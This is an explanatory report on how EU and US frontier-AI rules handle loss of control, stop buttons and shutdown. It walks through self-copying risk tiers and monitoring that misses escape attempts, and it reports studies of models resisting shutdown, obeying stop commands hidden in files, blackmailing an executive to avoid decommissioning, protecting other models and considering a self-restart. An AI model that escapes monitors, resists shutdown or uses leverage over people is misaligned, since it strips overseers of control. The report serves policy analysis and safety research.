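The Framework must define risk tiers that are measurable and based on capabilities, though a provider may add propensities or risk estimates. For risks outside the four in Appendix 1.4 it may use other criteria, but for loss of control it needs tiers. At least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer could define them like this:

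- **Tier 1.** The model can copy itself to another machine when someone tells it to and supplies the login details.
- **Tier 2.** It can obtain the login details itself and keep a copy running for a week.
- **Tier 3.** It can do this while the best available monitoring is watching.

The developer describes the safeguards it would need for each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The most obvious evidence of a model's tier is the test runs in which the developer told it to copy itself. If the model succeeded with supplied login details but never obtained its own, it has reached Tier 1.

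The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin when doing so. The margin allows for tests that missed something, safeguards that might fail, and the model becoming more capable after the assessment. For example, a model that completed four of the five steps needed to get its own login details should perhaps already count as Tier 2. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not set its size.

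If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become unacceptable soon, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the risk identification, the risk analysis and the decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The rule covers continued development and use as well as release, although it is less clear how far EU law applies to a model that its developer never places on the market.

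If three escapes a year are too many, the developer could sell the model only to vetted customers at first, train it to obey stop orders more reliably, or improve the monitoring of its commands. Samwald and colleagues mention defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards as one emerging measure. The relevant evidence then comes from a new round of tests with the safeguards on, including some in which people try to defeat them. If better monitoring misses one attempt in 200 instead of one in 20, the upper estimate falls from three escapes a year to 0.3. Under the Code, it is up to the developer to argue that 0.3 is acceptable.

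The security rules protect the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained network. They treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, so the developer has to guard against it copying its own parameters out of storage, for example by running it in isolated virtual machines. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from it. This reasoning applies better to theft than to loss of control, because a model can damage a company's network even if a stronger one is available for free.

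The last document is the Model Report, in which the developer justifies in detail why it accepts the risk and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risk, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The developer also describes how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which matters for loss of control if an AI system does part of the overseeing.

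The developer should send the AI Office the report by 1 March. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version by that date and the full report by 22 March, three weeks after customers start using the model. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

After release, the provider must monitor the model in use, report serious incidents, and update the Model Report if its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. At a meeting of signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In the example, a count of how often the model continues after a stop order from real customers would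 be better evidence than another 500 simulated runs.

### How Google and xAI set their thresholds

Companies' frameworks differ in what they measure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google's category closest to loss of control is misalignment, which version 3.1 merges with the category for AI research and development, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This makes some sense because a model that does much of a company's AI research also has the best opportunities to tamper with its successors. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

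xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, follows the Code's chapter and keeps loss of control as a separate risk domain. The company has tested for it by looking at behaviour. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published that April, loss of control is one of two headings under which xAI measured how the model behaves, while a separate assessment of capabilities covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

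An earlier xAI framework, from 2025, set a numerical behavioural threshold. xAI would deploy a system if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model card, xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Coding agents have tools and work with little supervision, so, as the post points out, it is odd to treat agentic coding as a low-risk use when the subject is loss of control.

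Capability thresholds and behavioural tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that could sabotage research code, but never does so in tests, might cross a capability level at Google and pass a behavioural test at xAI. A weak model that often lies would fail the behavioural test but stay below the capability level. Capability thresholds are more cautious, because a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. But they don't measure whether a model is inclined to resist anyone, which operators would most like to know. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities and makes propensities optional, so a limit on dishonesty alone would not meet its requirements for loss of control.

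Other signatories divide the subject differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has separate capability thresholds for loss of control and advanced autonomy. The Code classifies advanced autonomy as a source of risk rather than a separate risk.

### Who is responsible inside the company

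Somebody at the developer has to decide that 0.3 escapes a year is acceptable, and that person may also have promised customers a release on 1 March. Commitment 8 is about this conflict. A signatory must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, and it can be presumed to have done so properly if it follows a model arrangement. In the example, that arrangement would look like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Task in the example |
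|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run the risky business, such as the head of research | Manage the risk that the model copies itself, and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no such business role, such as a chief risk officer | Check the estimate and the tests behind it |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or an equivalent | Tell the board whether the whole process is adequate |
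| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Supervise how the company manages the risk |

The separation between the first two rows matters most. The executive who monitors the risk must not also be in charge of research or products. Small and mid-sized companies get simpler options.

Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. The people responsible for managing systemic risks need staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power, for example, a risk officer cannot repeat a test and has to rely on the research team's results. Signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

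The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how providers should interpret these rules. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities. Providers must also describe in their Frameworks how they allocate responsibility, so that the AI Office can see who is meant to be responsible before anything goes wrong.

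Researchers had already developed similar criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies on whether they have an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, internal audit of AI governance, a board committee for risk decisions and a strong risk culture. Google's framework could do better on such criteria, since the analysis of version 3.1 calls its new governance section "thin".

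### Who decides what is acceptable

Commitment 8 specifies who makes the decision but not what standard they apply. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office enforces against definitions it has little power over, because providers partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The Code's text largely supports this. The developer in the example defined its own tiers, chose its own safety margin and decided that 0.3 escapes were few enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the drafters removed detail on risk frameworks from the final version and gave more weight to general principles. Even for biological risk, where testing methods are arguably more mature, GovAI finds that providers have "considerable discretion" and that their evaluations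 are hard to compare.

Martino Lena goes too far, at least for signatories, in adding that providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. Signatories must justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. They must also record their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

The main reply to the objection is that the AI Office can reject a provider's criteria. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI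 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also has some outside standard to apply, because Frameworks and evaluations must be "state of the art". A provider whose tests are much weaker than its competitors' is therefore in breach, whatever its own Framework permits.

This reply works well for the quality of the tests but less well for the acceptance decision. The AI Office can tell the developer that 500 runs are too few or that the test network was unrealistic. It would find it much harder to show that 0.3 escapes a year is too many, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to compare it with. Aviation authorities, by contrast, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Comparison with other companies helps little when one measures capability and another behaviour, and if every provider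 is lenient, the state of the art will be too. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices providers make, which would make comparison easier but would still leave the choices to providers.

The AI Office can most easily challenge a provider that breaks its own rule. If a signatory now released a model with systemic risk at 71.9% under a Framework that set the limit at 50%, the AI Office could object without deciding what the right limit was. To avoid this, a provider can stay within its threshold or set one that its models are unlikely to exceed.

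## Evading control as a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

The figures in SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, determine which risks a developer has to address in its documents, but they don't limit how much risk it may take. The AI Act and the Code of Practice also don't specify how much loss-of-control risk is too much, and neither contains a figure for it.

Both figures belong to the definition of "catastrophic risk", on which most of the statute's duties depend. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. At least 51 people must be killed or seriously injured, or the damaged or lost property must be worth over $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

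- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

### Risk, contribution and harm

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Suppose the Californian developer that estimated 0.3 escaped copies of its model a year has a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. An escaped copy is not a catastrophe in itself, but if one escape in 10,000 led to more than $1 billion in damage, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 3 in 100,000 a year. SB 53 sets no probability at which such a risk becomes material, so the developer makes the first judgement.

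The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A model that no customer has used can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, as can a model that thieves might copy from the developer's servers.

The model does not have to be the only cause. If an agent wipes a hospital group's records and 60 patients suffer serious injuries, partly because the hospitals kept no backups, the agent has still materially contributed to the injuries. Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would pass the threshold.

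Property includes intangible property, which should cover destroyed data. A fall in a company's share price does not count. Whether lost sales count is less clear, because a shop that cannot open for a week loses income but may not lose any property.

### What counts as evading control

The EU's Code defines loss of control by what humans can no longer do, while California's definition depends on what the model does. If an engineer loses the only password to the control panel while a model is running, humans have lost control under the Code's definition, but the model has not evaded control under California's.

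SB 53 does not define "evading" either. On a narrow reading, a model evades control only if it does something to escape, such as copying itself to another machine or hiding its commands from a monitor. On a broad reading, a model also evades control if it carries on after someone with authority has told it to stop, even if it misunderstood the order.

The statute gives some support to the broad reading. In its findings, the legislature listed loss of control among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a malfunction doesn't require intent. Courts must also construe the statute liberally. But "loss of control" appears separately in the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report. A developer's lawyers would argue that the legislature therefore meant something different by loss of control than by evading control.

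The second kind of conduct, serious crimes and cyberattacks, has two conditions that evading control lacks. The act must be on the list, and meaningful human oversight must be absent. Three cases show where they come apart:

| Case | Unsupervised crime or cyberattack | Evading control |
|---|---|---|
| A company authorises an agent to tidy its cloud storage, and the agent keeps deleting files after the company orders it to stop | Probably not, since the agent had permission to delete files | Yes, on the broad reading |
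| A criminal tells an agent to break into banks and goes to bed | Yes | No, because the agent obeys its user |
| A hacker uses a model to attack banks and directs every step | No, because a human supervises | No |

As the last row shows, a $2 billion cyberattack falls outside the definition if a skilled criminal supervised the model closely enough. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would narrow this gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill expands the first kind of conduct to include help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, and it keeps "evading the control of its developer or user".

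A supervisor who approves an agent's commands without reading them, as the French recruiter did with the ranking in June, probably isn't providing "meaningful" oversight, so a theft by the agent would still meet the definition. Evading control meets it however good the supervision is, since a model can also evade someone who is watching it carefully.

### What "or user" adds

Suppose a freight company rents an agent that runs on the developer's servers, and the agent ignores the company's order to stop rerouting ships. The developer could cut off the agent's access within a minute, so the agent has not evaded the developer's control. Without the words "or user", this would not count as evading control, however much damage the agent did before it was cut off.

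The words "or user" matter even more for a model that customers can download. Once the freight company runs its own copy, the developer can't shut it down, and only the company can control it. Goodwin's summary leaves out users by describing this part of the definition as evading "developer control".

But the freight company has no duties under SB 53. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the law as unusual because it targets the developers of AI models instead of the "deployers" that use AI tools. The company does not have to assign someone to watch the agent, keep logs or suspend the agent after a failure, although an EU deployer of a high-risk system will have to do all three. It also does not have to tell the developer that the agent ignored an order.

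The developer must therefore assess a risk that arises in its customers' operations, though the customers have no duty to give it information. It can ask for reports in its contracts or monitor use of the model on its own servers. For a downloaded model, it may have to rely on what customers choose to report.

### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes several kinds of risk and harm:

- risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model
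- risks from lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute
- loss of the value of equity, such as shares

The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The public-information exclusion has little to do with loss of control, because it concerns what a model tells people. The exclusion for other software probably changes few outcomes, because the definition already requires a material contribution. It still looks more important than the first, since agents always work through other programs. If an agent deletes one folder and a faulty backup program then erases the copies at 40 other sites, the developer will blame the backup program.

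### Two agents measured against the thresholds

An architecture firm uses an agent built on a frontier model to manage its archive. The firm tells the agent to stop deleting old drawings, but it continues and destroys data worth $5 million. The agent has arguably evaded its user's control in a single incident, and the data are property, but the damage is only 0.5% of the definition's $1 billion threshold.

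The event can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns what could happen. If a thousand firms used the same agent, a faulty update could make them all lose control of it on the same night. At $5 million per firm, damage at 201 of them would exceed $1 billion. A developer that learned of the first case should find out whether the cause was specific to one archive or common to all its customers.

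Suppose the agent ignores stop orders at 400 firms and destroys $5 million of data at each, for a total of $2 billion. Whether this is catastrophic depends mostly on the meaning of "single incident", which SB 53 does not define. If one update caused all 400 failures overnight, a court would probably see one incident. If the failures happened over a year, each after a different misunderstanding, they would be 400 separate incidents, none near the threshold. The case is harder to classify if one flaw causes failures at different firms over several months.

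If only $900 million of the $2 billion loss were destroyed data and the rest were lost sales, the developer could argue that the property damage stayed below the threshold. If the agents had deleted the data because the firms mistakenly told them to, no model would have evaded anyone's control.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, left out the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, from the same two lead sponsors, restored it a month later.

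### What developers must publish and follow

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

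Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers little more than contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The system card that companies publish with a new model can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

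None of this prevents a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a bill analysis written shortly before SB 53 passed, states that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but need not meet any particular standard. A developer could apparently comply with SB 53 even if it announced that it accepts a 5% chance of a catastrophic loss of control and then released the model. Other law, such as liability for negligence, would still apply. A signatory of the EU's Code, by contrast, must at least justify to the AI Office any decision that a risk is acceptable, and must withhold or restrict the model if it decides the risk is not acceptable.

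SB 53 does enforce a large developer's own promises, since a developer that breaks its framework faces a fine. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to 500 test runs before each release. The duty to justify changes partly counters this, because a company that has promised 500 runs cannot quietly replace them with something vaguer. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

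The whistleblower rules give the state a way to learn what the published documents omit. A frontier developer may not stop certain employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it.

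These rules cover any foundation model of a frontier developer, including those below the compute threshold, but they protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who hears from the architecture firm about the deleted drawings has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a safety researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the case was a sign of a much larger danger, or that the developer had broken the statute.

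### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended act as closer to California's law, with enforcement from January 2027. The act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "or user", so New York would treat the two agents above the same way.

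| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs |
| Whistleblowers | Special protections | No special protections |
| Supervising body | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

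New York's law uses the words "in detail," so a framework that mentions loss of control in two sentences might satisfy California but not New York. A developer will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's wording may determine how much information Californians receive.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. New York also has a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents and higher fines for repeated violations.

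### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted either law. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but that requires federal law capable of preempting it.

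In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

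However, pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law even without preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could displace SB 53 more directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. A narrower draft from June 2026 would ban state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to have the greatest effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's similar bill, SB 315. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

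Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill would preempt laws already in force, although Trahan's office named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the clause's targets.

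The FRONTIER Act would also set a standard for acceptable risk, which SB 53 avoids. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act might therefore replace California's law with a stricter federal one. In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, so that the federal rules would be a minimum.

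*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Whether the thresholds are too high

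Critics can object that SB 53 covers disasters but misses the failures that come before them. Its $1 billion threshold is close to the $1.4 billion below which Stix and colleagues classify an event as a Deviation, so almost everything in that category, including the wiped database and the architecture firm's lost drawings, is too small for SB 53. Yet these are the failures a developer or regulator could learn from while the damage is still small.

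Late amendments made this worse. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm. They also removed independent audits, which might have revealed smaller failures. In *AISN #63*, the Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

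SB 53 does not require developers to collect reports of small failures, and their customers have no duty to supply any. A conscientious developer will still study such failures for signs of larger ones, because the law requires it to assess what could happen. The law also provides for no regular review of the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to those figures.

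The drafters had reasons for a narrow law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose report strongly emphasized transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then built SB 53 around the group's findings. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not always consistently or sufficiently. Requiring them to do so would give the state evidence without burdening smaller companies, and legislators could pass further laws if less advanced models became dangerous.

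That reasoning strongly supports the decision not to set a ceiling on risk. Developers cannot yet measure the chance of a catastrophic loss of control with much confidence, so a legal limit of, say, one in a million a year would be hard to apply. The reasoning gives less support to the high thresholds, because the most useful evidence for a law meant to gather it would come from small failures, which are more common and do not kill anybody.

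Politics probably explains more of the result. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still listed as opponents days before it passed.

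## The stop button requirement and models that resist shutdown

SB 53 makes large developers describe how they manage the risk that a model evades control, but it does not require them to be able to switch the model off. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required the capability for a "full shutdown", according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Perez finds no other provision in the Act that requires anyone to build in the capacity to halt.

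### What a safe halt involves

The Act does not define a safe state, and what counts as one depends on the system. Credit scoring is an easy case because the software simply stops returning scores when the loan officer presses stop, and no machinery is left moving. The bank still has to decide what happens to applications that arrive while the system is stopped. If its website treats a missing score as a rejection, all of those applicants will be rejected, so a safe halt would send their applications to a person.

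If a surgical robot's stop button simply cuts the power while an instrument is inside a patient, the arm may stay clamped on a blood vessel. To stop safely, the arm probably has to hold still and let the surgeon release and withdraw the instrument by hand. Older industries have the same problem. An escalator can usually stop at once, but stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

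Even when a stop button works, someone has to press it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task combines these difficulties. Suppose the German firm turns its hiring tool into an agent that reads applications, emails rejections and moves each file to an archive. After 140 of 300 rejections, the retailer's recruiter notices that the agent is using the criteria for a different job. If the program ends instantly, 140 people have been wrongly rejected, 160 have heard nothing, and one file may be in neither the inbox nor the archive. A better design would hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, finish or reverse the current step, and show the recruiter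 a list of everything the agent has done. It would also stop anything the agent had started elsewhere, such as a second agent working through half the pile or a job scheduled for that night. Perez notes that many agents now in use cannot reverse their actions.

An orderly halt takes longer than an abrupt one, and the agent keeps acting during the cleanup. If the model does the cleanup, the halt depends on the model completing it.

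### The assumption behind the button

Perez argues that law has always relied on machines being inert, even though people may scheme against a rule. An escalator has no influence on whether its stop button works, and Volkswagen's cars cheated in emissions tests because managers and engineers had arranged it. Article 14 makes the same assumption, since it requires the provider to supply a stop button but does not mention how the system might respond to it.

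Whether the assumption holds depends on where the button acts. A separate program turns the model's output into actions, using passwords and accounts that the program holds. A button that revokes a password or cuts a connection acts on that program, so the model's next output makes no difference. But a developer can also build a button that only sends the model a message asking it to stop, in which case stopping depends on how the model responds. In a third arrangement, the button acts on the program, but the agent has enough access to the computer to interfere with the shutdown.

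### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, a group that works on catastrophic AI risks, tested the third arrangement in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked models to solve maths problems and fetch each new one with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

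Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they made clear that it should allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

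Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a software maker writes, than when it was in the user's message. A provider that wanted its product to stop on request would naturally put that instruction in the system prompt. Perez reports that the highest rate of resistance for any model was 97%. In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

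Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because they counted anything except going straight to the shutdown as a failure, even an attempt to hand in answers early. The model complied in 7% of runs without a warning and in 84% when the researchers instructed it in advance to allow shutdown. When they specified that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even after they told it that they would wipe it and install a newer model.

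The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the request came after they had finished the maths. In 89% of the failed runs with the simple warning, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

Palisade agreed with much of this. Its researchers said they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that the models were resisting shutdown to finish the task. They disagreed that clear instructions solve the problem, since some models in their own tests still resisted when told to give shutdown priority. They also argued that one can always find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, but that this does not explain why the behaviour arises or when it will return.

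Thorstad, who doubts that such results support fears of an existential catastrophe, adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, that the evidence came from a single study of one task, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer much about catastrophes, but they matter less for Article 14, whose requirements do not depend on a model's motives. A recruiter whose agent keeps sending rejections has the same problem whether the agent is protecting itself or putting its task first. If ambiguity is the cause, ordinary deployers will meet it often, because a retailer won't test an instruction 1,000 times before using it. The DeepMind result does give providers a simple step to take, which is to state the priority of a stop request and explain how to obey it.

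### Models released since then

Newer models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions to seven current models and inserted a stop request at different points. The sessions came from two standard benchmarks and from real developers' conversations with an AI. The request had six versions, ranging from a plain order to stop to a warning that the budget was nearly used up. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

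The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read while working. The correct response was to ignore the request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the harder benchmark.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
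| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column shows the opposite failure, in which a model stops for someone with no authority to stop it. Anyone who can get a sentence into a document that Gemini 3.1 Pro reads has a good chance of halting it, so a job applicant could perhaps stop the retailer's agent with a line in a CV. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. A stop button therefore needs a way to verify who is pressing it, which Article 14(4)(e) does not mention.

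Suspicion that the request was fake explains only some of the refusals. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check confirmed the request was genuine. Some models prioritized the unfinished task, and Kimi K3 took a budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without a signature check, 77% of failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

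Biyani and colleagues tested only how models answer a message. They blocked the agents' commands, so no agent could tamper with anything, and cutting off the program would have ended all 63,000 sessions. Their method also cannot catch an agent that prevents the request from being made, which an agent could do through blackmail. Perez reports that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them and blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) covered, models acted to keep other models running, which is a problem for any provider that uses one AI system to supervise another.

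IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure, describes an OpenAI model that was assisting a researcher when it read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart it, then dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption, and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment but thought that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The case is mild, and most of what the model did was helpful, but the person who announced the update presumably did not expect the model to take part in it.

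### Whether an unreliable stop complies

Suppose the German firm's stop button sends the agent a message, and the agent ignores it one time in fifty. Article 14 sets no maximum failure rate. The firm could also argue that the overseer must be able to intervene "or" interrupt, and only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a recruiter who can recall emails and correct the shortlist already has enough control.

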